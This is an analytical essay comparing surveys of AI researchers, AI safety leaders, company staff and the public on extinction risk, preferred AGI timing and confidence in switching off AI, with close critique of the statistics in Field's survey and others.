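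Journalists and campaigners often cite two survey results on how researchers view extinction risk that seem to conflict. In the UCL survey, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher.

UCL's figure comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. When UCL researchers sorted the answers into categories, the largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while existential risk came to 3.4%. Karanam, the main person who sorted the answers, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling or aligning advanced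 AI. UCL counted that group separately, at 4.0%.

Adding the smaller categories for advanced AI, loss of human agency and unspecified fears about safety brings the total to at most 12%, because one answer could count in up to three categories. So most of the researchers who opposed developing AI as quickly as possible must have named a different worry or none. Besides people who fear extinction, someone worried about fake news or unemployment might also want slower development, to give governments more time to respond.

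O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as evidence that AI safety researchers pay too much attention to speculative risks. It does show that extinction isn't what most AI researchers think of first. But asking for a single biggest worry doesn't measure how seriously people take other risks. Drivers who worry most about repair costs may still take the risk of a crash seriously enough to wear a seat belt.

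Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also put ordinary harms first. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same survey produced the 5% median estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. A researcher can easily hold that estimate and think misinformation is the more pressing problem.

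Some researchers don't want to slow AI down even though they think it has at least a 5% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. In AI Impacts' survey, 58% thought the chance was that high, and 65% preferred progress at the current speed or faster. If the 675 people who answered the question about speed were typical, at least 23% of researchers held both views. They may expect large benefits, or doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer.

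### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thinks they focus on how much people should worry, and that researchers should instead analyse each risk carefully and work out policies to reduce it.

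Another problem the article raises is that some questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, and a 5% chance of extinction if they do. That comes to a 2% chance of extinction from these machines, but the survey would record 5%.

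This is a fair criticism of the question about the long-run impact of such machines. But the result doesn't depend on the assumption, because AI Impacts also asked three questions about extinction without it, and the median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%.

The 10% answer points to a different weakness. It came from a question about extinction, or something similarly bad, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than AI causing the same outcome for any reason, yet the median for the broader question was 5%. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of researchers should have had similar opinions. Describing how the disaster would happen seems to have made it sound more likely.

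Wording can matter far more than that. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't.

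Other critics were more concerned about who took part. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts hadn't recruited from conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But 59% of those who did respond thought extremely bad outcomes at least 5% likely, almost the same as the figure for all respondents, so more replies from senior researchers probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

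AI Impacts denies that worried researchers distorted the results. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it offered everyone $50 to take part. About 15% of people who looked at the questions answered none, but 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to join a survey to promote their opinion on the subject.

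AI Impacts' reply to concerns about its funding is less complete. Some of its funders also support work on existential risk. The group answers that it has little reason to please any of them because funding for this kind of survey is easy to find. That may be true, but people who study existential risk for a living will tend to ask about it whoever funds them. Similarly, UCL's researchers, who think the subject gets too much attention, asked a question that made it look minor.

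AI Impacts also has criticisms of UCL's survey, including that it seems to leave out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues received 5,318 and analysed 4,260. They kept only those from people who had clicked to consent, which presumably explains the difference.

AI Impacts' question about the speed of progress avoids most of these objections because it doesn't mention extinction or assume that anyone will build machines that can do everything. Respondents had probably come across the topic of extinction earlier in the survey, which may have made a few of them more cautious, but they still split almost evenly.

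### Which experts

Different groups of experts report very different levels of worry. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before attending the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. When AI Impacts asked researchers who had published AI papers almost the same question about the next 100 years, the median was 5%.

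Most of the gap is probably due to selection. People who think AI poses little danger seldom become leaders in AI safety, and those who do might not be invited to a conference on existential risk. Some of the 59 may also have raised their estimates in the more than two years between the surveys.

Experts in forecasting give much lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%. AI experts in the same study said 3%. The question covered only extinction, which explains some of the difference from the other surveys. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputations by predicting events a few months or years away, and nobody can check yet whether they are as good at predicting the rest of the century.

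None of these estimates is a preferred date for AGI. The 59 safety leaders gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, but the survey didn't ask when they wanted it. It did ask where people trying to reduce existential risk should put more of their resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, while only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One respondent wanted "much more" spent on a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and complained that it wasn't a separate category. Others who chose advocacy may have wanted safety standards rather than a pause.

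### People who work at AI companies

Staff at AI companies are a small share of respondents in the researcher surveys. Of the people AAAI (2025) surveyed, two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. In UCL's sample, 23% worked in industry or the public sector. Many people in industry work for firms that use AI or build specialised systems, and have nothing to do with AGI.

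UCL found that researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% compared with 4%). But Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk was about the same in industry and academia.

Anthropic surveyed its own staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared the staff's expectations with those of US adults. Among staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

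A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It also reports that when the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median answers implied US economic growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

The main findings cover what people expect, not how fast they want AI to develop. More than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a July 2026 statement about the pace, but the signatures come only from people who agree with it.

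No AI company seems to have published a survey of when its staff think AGI should be built. Such a survey would be useful but hard to interpret, because many employees own shares that would gain from fast progress, and people who think nobody should build AGI are unlikely to apply to work at these companies. Employees might also worry that their managers would see their answers.

### The same questions for researchers and the public

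Researchers and the public don't seem to have answered the same question about when to build AGI, so comparing UCL's 29% with a poll of American voters would tell us little. But some surveys have asked both groups matching questions about AI, and researchers were usually more positive.

UCL reused several questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of British adults. Of the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms, and both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed mainly about the benefits: 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

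That could lead to different preferences about speed even if the two groups agreed completely about risk.

Pew Research Center found a similar pattern when it surveyed American experts and the American public between August and October 2024. The 1,013 experts were recruited from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of these, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

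The survey question closest to whether AGI should never be built is about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives the world and may feel pleasure or pain. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Among researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed.

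AGI might not have subjective experience, and an AI that had it might not be very intelligent, so these figures don't measure views on AGI. They do show that the two groups can differ widely on whether to build something even when they expect it at about the same time. Both groups gave 2050 as the median year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. The public was somewhat more likely to think it will never exist.

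Researchers were also less likely than the public to support regulating such systems immediately (41% compared with 66%). Pew found a smaller gap, perhaps because it asked about AI in general, which already exists, and many researchers see little need to regulate a kind of AI they think nobody has built yet.

Two-thirds of the researchers opposed a legal ban on building machines that can feel. Among the public, 41% opposed a ban and 31% supported one. Some Americans seem to think developers should never build such machines but don't want the government to forbid it, though each person saw a random half of the statements, so not everyone answered both questions.

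## Which technical beliefs go with which position

Field's survey seems to be the only one that asked AI experts both when people should build AGI and how they think it would behave. The experts who wanted AGI sooner were more confident that people could switch it off and less worried about catastrophe. But the survey was small, and the paper contains several mistakes. In the much larger UCL survey, researchers who think AGI is inevitable are keener on speed than those who don't, which at first seems hard to reconcile with Field's findings.

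### What Field asked

Field emailed about 100 PhD students and roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, in addition to the NeurIPS authors. He apparently collected the 111 responses in 2024, and the paper came out in January 2025.

Respondents first rated how well they knew eight concepts, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four came from ordinary machine learning: machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data) and Markov random fields (a way of modelling how variables depend on their neighbours). The other four came from AI safety: the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), instrumental convergence, and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and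 better informed).

Respondents also rated nine statements on a five-point scale of agreement, before and after reading a short text. To write the statements, Field transcribed 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates put the case for AI risk to AI experts. He used the language model Claude to pick out the experts' objections and reworded the top nine. Gates held the interviews in 2022, so the statements may miss objections that became common after ChatGPT.

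The table gives the ratings before the reading.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
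| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
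| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which means that only seven of them rated the statements. Field writes that support for the statement about AI welfare was similar across groups, but the safety researchers' average was a full point higher than any other group's.

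### When each occupation wants AGI

Field reports the timing answers as percentages. They correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Occupation | As fast as possible | Soon | Eventually | Never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 13 (23%) | 16 (28%) | 23 (40%) | 5 (9%) | 57 |
| Industry | 5 (36%) | 4 (29%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) | 14 |
| AI safety researchers | 0 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) | 0 | 8 |
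| Other | 2 (29%) | 2 (29%) | 3 (43%) | 0 | 7 |
| Everyone | 20 (23%) | 24 (28%) | 36 (42%) | 6 (7%) | 86 |

The total is 86 because about a quarter of the 111 respondents evidently didn't reach this question. The paper's chart gives group sizes of 73 academics and 18 people in industry, as if nearly all the respondents had reached it. The text also says that industry professionals had varied preferences, "with 36 preferring rapid development". That must be the 36% in the chart, which is five people, since 36 can't be a head count in a group of 18, let alone 14.

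"Eventually, but not soon" was the most common answer, but the sample split almost evenly, with 44 people wanting AGI soon or as fast as possible and 42 wanting it later or never. Industry respondents seem keener on speed than academics, but the difference is only about two people. Five of the 14 in industry chose "as fast as possible", and about three would have if they had chosen it at the same rate as academics.

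None of Field's eight safety researchers chose "never". Of the six people who did, five were academics and one worked in industry. The safety researchers therefore seem closer to people who want safety testing first than to Yampolskiy, although most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

### The off switch

Respondents who want AGI soon and those who never want it built differ clearly on the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. The first group gave it an average of 3.4, and the second, which has only six people, gave it 1.8. Field writes that the first group "tend to agree", but 3.4 is less than half a point above neutral, and the second group rejects the statement much more firmly than the first accepts it.

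The whole sample averaged 2.76, so the people who chose the remaining two answers probably averaged about 2.6 combined. If those who want AGI as fast as possible were as confident as the "soon" group, those who chose "eventually" would have averaged only about 2.1. The biggest difference in confidence would then be between people who want AGI soon and people who want it eventually, and the second group would trust the off switch almost as little as people who never want AGI.

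However, people who doubt that an AGI could be reliably switched off don't necessarily think it should never be built. The seven safety researchers who rated the statement gave it an average of 1.29, which means none of them agreed with it. Yet all eight who answered the timing question want AGI at some point, and two of them want it soon. Someone can think that nobody could reliably switch off an AGI built today and still expect researchers to fix that.

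Confidence in the off switch also doesn't explain why more people in industry want maximum speed, since they were slightly less confident in it than the academics were. The differences were larger on two other statements. People in industry agreed more that AIs will be tools without goals and that people overstate catastrophic risks. But hardly anyone in industry thought safety work wastes time, and their average agreement with that statement was the lowest of the three groups. So those who want to hurry don't seem to think safety research is holding them back.

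Field links preferences about when to build AGI to views on how serious the risk is. The paper calls this link one of the strongest in the data but doesn't report the coefficient.

### Tools and agents

Field saw two clusters of belief in his diagram of correlated answers. In the tool view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the agent view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

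According to Field, people who take the tool view, seeing AI as comparable to other software, tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety. People who take the agent view, seeing future AI as more like a new species, know more of the safety vocabulary, are more likely to be safety researchers, and are less likely to work as engineers.

Field compares this with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach and a philosophy approach. People taking the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. People taking the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems. This could explain why two competent people disagree about the off switch, since one is picturing a program on a server and the other is picturing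 a system that has already considered that people could switch its server off.

The clusters group answers rather than people, though, and many respondents gave answers from both. Since 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Those views are compatible, since someone who thinks the risk is 2% can be concerned about it and still think that people who say 50% are overstating it. Industry respondents leaned towards saying both that future AIs will have no drives of their own and that advanced AIs will develop them, which is harder to reconcile.

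Another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, also found a large middle group. As O'Donovan and colleagues describe it, the study sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both. Only about 10% were sceptical and 21% simply positive. The study concerned AI's effects on society and didn't cover drives or off switches, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume experts fall into two groups.

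Some respondents also had a worry that neither cluster covers. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That person could agree with every statement in the tool view and still want AGI much later, because a corporation could use an obedient tool unethically. Another respondent called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal", meaning that an AI could have a lot of one and none of the other. So people can hold the tool view without thinking that AI will stay weak.

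### Knowing the vocabulary

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16% must have known a little about it. This means at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure is higher because it should include everyone who ticked "Heard of it".

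Forty-seven percent of respondents knew the alignment problem at least fairly well, compared with 23% for scalable oversight and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition. But 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, and that doesn't mean they didn't understand machine learning.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. This is too weak to meet the 0.25 cut-off for a line in Field's diagram, but in his conclusion he describes the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern as strong.

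Two comparisons make the difference look larger:

| Statement | Agreed, among those who knew the concept | Agreed, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off badly behaved AIs (concept: scalable oversight) | 15% | 41% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals (concept: instrumental convergence) | 29% | 41% |

The 15% is probably three or four people. The safety researchers also account for part of the gap, because they are likely to know about scalable oversight from their work and none of them agreed with the statement about the off switch.

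Field suggests that many experts are sceptical more because they haven't come across the arguments than because they disagree with them. This may be true of some, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least one respondent in seven therefore accepted the idea while being barely familiar with the term. In the AI Impacts survey, too, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject were typically as worried as the rest.

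### Four things to read

Field could test this explanation directly, because he gave respondents something to read. If experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments, meeting one should make them less so. The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four texts, which took up to five minutes to read:

- an excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarising the fear that AI will pursue the wrong aims;
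- an excerpt from Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us";
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a vivid scenario set in the near future;
- a *Wired* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small for Field to rule out chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, several objected to extending a trend on a graph into the future. One complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid" restrictions while enemy nations overtook it. Reading about alignment was unlikely to remove that objection, because it concerned who builds AGI.

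Field takes the small effect as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that experts find it hard to change their minds. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that sceptics mostly lack exposure. If five minutes of exposure has little effect, either they need much more of it or they disagree for other reasons. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

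The readings may also have affected the timing answers. The timing question probably came after the readings, since 87 people got past them and 86 gave a preferred time. Three-quarters of the respondents would then have just read a warning about technology. But the readings changed other answers little, so they probably moved few people from "soon" to "eventually".

### Thinking AGI inevitable and wanting it quickly

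UCL's survey of researchers in June and July 2024 had a much bigger sample but covered only one belief about AGI. Of the researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), describes "a sense of technological inevitability" in AI research, which slightly overstates the finding, since nearly half the sample didn't agree.

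O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. According to Tech Brew, they were also more likely to think that AI has more benefits than risks, a view held by 54% of all the researchers.

People who think AGI is inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry about AI (5%, compared with 1% of those who don't think it is inevitable). The 5% probably applies to each worry separately, because 3.4% of the whole sample named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment or control. This greater worry is compatible with the group's greater enthusiasm for speed, since different members could account for each. Around nine in ten of the group had some other main worry, and they could easily account for all of the extra enthusiasm.

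Sceptics may explain as much of the link as believers do. Among researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable, 10% said hype was their main worry, compared with 2% of those who do. Someone who thinks AGI is mostly a sales pitch has little reason to want companies to rush, and may think the rush is wasting money and talent. So believing that AGI won't arrive can lead someone to want a slower pace without fearing AGI.

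Field's safety researchers seem to fit the opposite pattern, in which thinking that AGI is achievable goes with wanting to wait. They were the most likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Three-quarters of them want AGI "eventually, but not soon", and none wants it as fast as possible.

The most likely explanation for the contrast is what each group expects AGI to do. UCL's believers tend to expect benefits, and someone who expects AGI to cure diseases has more reason to hurry if it can be built. Field's safety researchers expect it to be dangerous and hard to switch off, so believing that it can be built makes delay more urgent for them. Some of the contrast may also arise because the two surveys asked about different things. A researcher can think that AGI is inevitable but needs a completely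 new method, and UCL asked how fast people should develop AI, which includes software for reading X-rays.

The UCL team could check this with the answers it already has. If the explanation is right, then among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, those who worry most about existential risk should be less keen on speed than the rest. The team doesn't seem to have published that comparison.

In two other groups of experts, certain beliefs about AI went with greater worry, though neither result shows when these experts would prefer AGI to be built. Among the 59 AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026, those who expected AGI sooner tended to think catastrophe more likely, but the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (r = −0.25). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned AI, while the others leaned towards spending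 less. In the 2025 interviews about automated research, Field and colleagues found that people who expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves were more likely to worry about oversight.

### Perceived risk among the public

The best data on how beliefs relate to preferences about the pace of AI development come from the public. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses responses from 1,099 US adults to the AIMS survey of May to July 2023, a sample about ten times the size of Field's. It measures perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, that they may harm people in the United States, and that they may harm future generations.

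| Correlation with | Support for slowing AI down | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.26 |

The link between perceived risk and support for restrictions is far stronger than the link in Field's survey between familiarity with instrumental convergence and concern. Among people with similar trust, backgrounds and exposure to AI, those one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher in support for a ban. Age, sex, income, politics and other background characteristics explained only 6% to 8% of the differences in support. Adding trust and perceived risk raised the share to 46%.

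But "AI may harm me" isn't much of a technical belief, because a truck driver who expects to lose his job and a physicist who expects AI to escape human control could give the same answer. Respondents were also much surer that AI would harm future generations than that it would cause extinction, averaging 5.07 and 3.86 respectively on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

The survey question closest to Field's off-switch statement is whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. It makes up a third of the score for trust in AI companies, so people who trusted creators to stay in control probably tended to oppose a slowdown. The paper gives an average answer of 4.84 on a scale from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"), but this seems to be a copying error, because a question about government has exactly the same average and spread. The average for the whole score implies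 that the correct figure is about 3.4, slightly on the side of "no".

Trust in government, on its own, had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI down (−0.05), partly because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies. Among people who trusted companies and AI systems equally, those who trusted the government more were more likely to support both a slowdown and a ban. So two people can agree about the danger and about the companies but disagree about a ban because only one of them thinks the government could enforce it.

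## What the correlations show and what they do not

The weakest correlation shown as a line in Field's diagram of beliefs was 0.25, which is hard to measure precisely with 111 people. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.42, so the two answers might be almost unrelated, or about as closely related as Americans' distrust of AI companies and their support for a slowdown. Only 86 people gave a preferred time for AGI, so a correlation of 0.25 with that answer has a wider interval, 0.04 to 0.44. These intervals are calculated by converting r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) in a sample of n people, then going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back.

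### Luck, and seven people

Field collected one preferred time, nine opinions and eight ratings of familiarity from each person. Those 18 answers make 153 pairs. Even if all the answers were unrelated, about eight pairs would pass the usual test of statistical significance (p < 0.05), because a pair of unrelated answers passes it one time in twenty.

By chance alone, only one to three of the 153 pairs would reach Field's correlation cut-off of 0.25, depending on how many people answered. The lines joining those pairs would also fall at random, whereas Field's lines join opinions that make sense together. The clusters are therefore probably real, though any single line might be due to chance.

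The sizes of the correlations are less trustworthy. Field chose the statements for the diagram because they had the strongest correlations, and the strongest correlations in a sample tend to be overestimates. If the true correlation between two answers were 0.15, about one in seven samples of 111 people would show a correlation of 0.25 or more, overstating the true value by at least two-thirds.

Careless answers, by contrast, make correlations look weaker than they are. If 60% of the variation in each answer reflects a stable opinion and the rest comes from mood or misreading, a true correlation of 0.42 between two opinions will be measured as 0.25. Nobody knows whether this error is larger here than the one that inflates correlations.

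The safety researchers, most of whom came from one fellowship, could also account for part of some correlations. The seven who rated the statements gave an average rating about 1.6 points lower than everyone else's to the statement that people can always switch AIs off, and 1.7 points lower to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. If they were seven of 86 respondents, these differences would create a correlation of about 0.13 between the two statements, even if everyone else's answers to them were unrelated.

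They explain much less of the link between risk and timing. Their preferred times weren't so different from other people's. With the four timing answers numbered 1 to 4, they would contribute a correlation of only about 0.06. Anyone with the data could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

People who gave up partway are harder to account for. Of the 86 who answered the timing question, 23% wanted AGI as fast as possible. If the 25 missing people were included, the figure would be between 18% (if none of them agreed) and 41% (if all of them did). This was much less of a problem for AI Impacts because 95% of its respondents reached the end of the survey. It calculated that its median estimates of extinction risk would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped a question.

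A bigger survey reduces the role of luck. With the 4,260 respondents in UCL's survey, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.25 would be only 0.22 to 0.28. But O'Donovan and colleagues sorted researchers' worries into 51 categories and looked for differences on five characteristics, such as gender and employer. That allows up to 255 comparisons, of which about 13 would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck even if the groups did not differ.

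O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name privacy as their main worry (5% compared with 2%). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.00002), but it isn't obvious why expecting AGI would make anyone worry about privacy. They warn that their test shows a difference between the groups and not what caused it.

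### Why two answers go together

People who want AGI soon are more confident than people who never want it that a badly behaved AI can be switched off. The obvious explanation is that this confidence makes them want AGI sooner. A network engineer who knows how quickly the power to a data centre can be cut might decide that an early AGI is worth the risk. To test this explanation, researchers could give good evidence about off switches to a randomly chosen half of a group and see whether that half then wanted AGI sooner than the other half. The evidence would have to exclude anything else that might change their minds, such as cures for diseases.

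The preference might instead cause the belief. An AI start-up founder who would go bankrupt during a pause has a strong reason to hope that off switches work. Campbell and Kay argued in *Solution Aversion* (2014) that people often deny a problem because they dislike the solution that usually comes with it. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, but 55% did when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers didn't change.

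The same thing happened to people on the left when the subject was crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the number of violent break-ins if the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If 40 Republicans saw each climate policy, the 33-point gap could easily have been anywhere from 13 to 53 points. Larger experiments since then have given less support to theories of this kind. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, let about 800 US adults take $20 that would otherwise go to fighting climate change, and 41% took it. A similar group could only choose which climate charity received the money. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that people are the main cause of global warming.

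If people deny climate change to excuse their own selfishness, participants who could take the $20 should have guessed that more scientists were doubtful. They guessed slightly fewer, 33 compared with 36, a difference that could be due to chance. But a founder would lose much more than $20 in a pause, and participants also earned money for accurate guesses, which people forming an opinion about AGI do not. The experiment tested self-interest, not dislike of a policy, so it doesn't directly contradict Campbell and Kay.

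*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by between one and four percentage points. The effects hardly differed between parties, which counts against the idea that the right framing will win over one side in particular.

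A version for AI would be easy to run. Researchers could show everyone the same evidence of danger, tell half of them that the remedy is a worldwide pause and the other half that it is better engineering, and then ask everyone how dangerous AI is. If the first half rated AI less dangerous, especially if the difference came from people who hate the idea of a pause, then some of the correlation between beliefs about risk and views on timing would exist because people's preferences about timing shape their beliefs about risk.

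A third possibility is that a general feeling about AI produces both answers. In a 2000 study by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who learned that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits often judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Someone who loves using AI might similarly feel that it would be easy to switch off and want more of it soon. Researchers could test for this by telling people only about a benefit of AI, then asking how easy it would be to switch off.

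A general feeling for or against AI can't explain everybody's answers. If it did, people who see large benefits would see small risks, and the reverse. But in Bao and colleagues' survey of AI scientists, as O'Donovan and colleagues report it, only about 30% fitted that pattern, and a larger group saw both large benefits and large risks. About 30% of the public fitted it too, although most of those were sceptics. In Field's survey, the belief that some AIs may deserve moral concern correlated only weakly with the other beliefs, though it isn't clear whether someone who likes AI should be expected to hold it.

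People also choose jobs and reading that suit the views they already have. A student who becomes frightened of AI at 19 may apply for a safety fellowship, read about scalable oversight there, and answer a survey at 25 as a well-informed, worried safety researcher. The fellowship might have taught the student a lot without changing their opinion. To separate what people learned from what they already thought, researchers would have to survey students before they choose a field and survey them again years later.

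Finally, two questions may partly measure the same belief. The statement "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" nearly contradicts the claim that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs. People who read both carefully will tend to agree with one and disagree with the other, so a correlation between them mostly shows that people answer consistently. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI would be a catastrophe might choose "never" to express that belief.

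Overlapping wording is less of a problem for the off-switch statement, because it is about what engineers can do rather than how bad the result would be. A survey could test this with even narrower questions, such as how long a cloud company would take to stop every copy of a model. If the answers still predicted preferred dates, overlapping wording would be an unlikely explanation for the correlation.

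All five explanations could be true of the same person. The frightened student could take a job in AI safety, learn there that off switches are unreliable, and become more frightened.

### Whether sceptics just haven't heard the arguments

Field suggests that sceptics mostly haven't come across the arguments. This suggestion rests on the correlation of −0.23 (95% interval roughly −0.40 to −0.05) between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated.

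The correlation could also arise the other way around, if people who find the argument for AI risk convincing read more about it and learn the vocabulary, while people who find it silly stop reading. Similarly, most people who don't believe in astrology couldn't define a trine, but teaching them the word wouldn't make them believers.

O'Donovan and colleagues write that scientists and policymakers have often blamed the public's mistrust of a technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. Field's suggestion applies a similar explanation to the scientists themselves. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that is true of AI safety, knowing more could make a researcher less sure either that catastrophe is coming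 or that it isn't.

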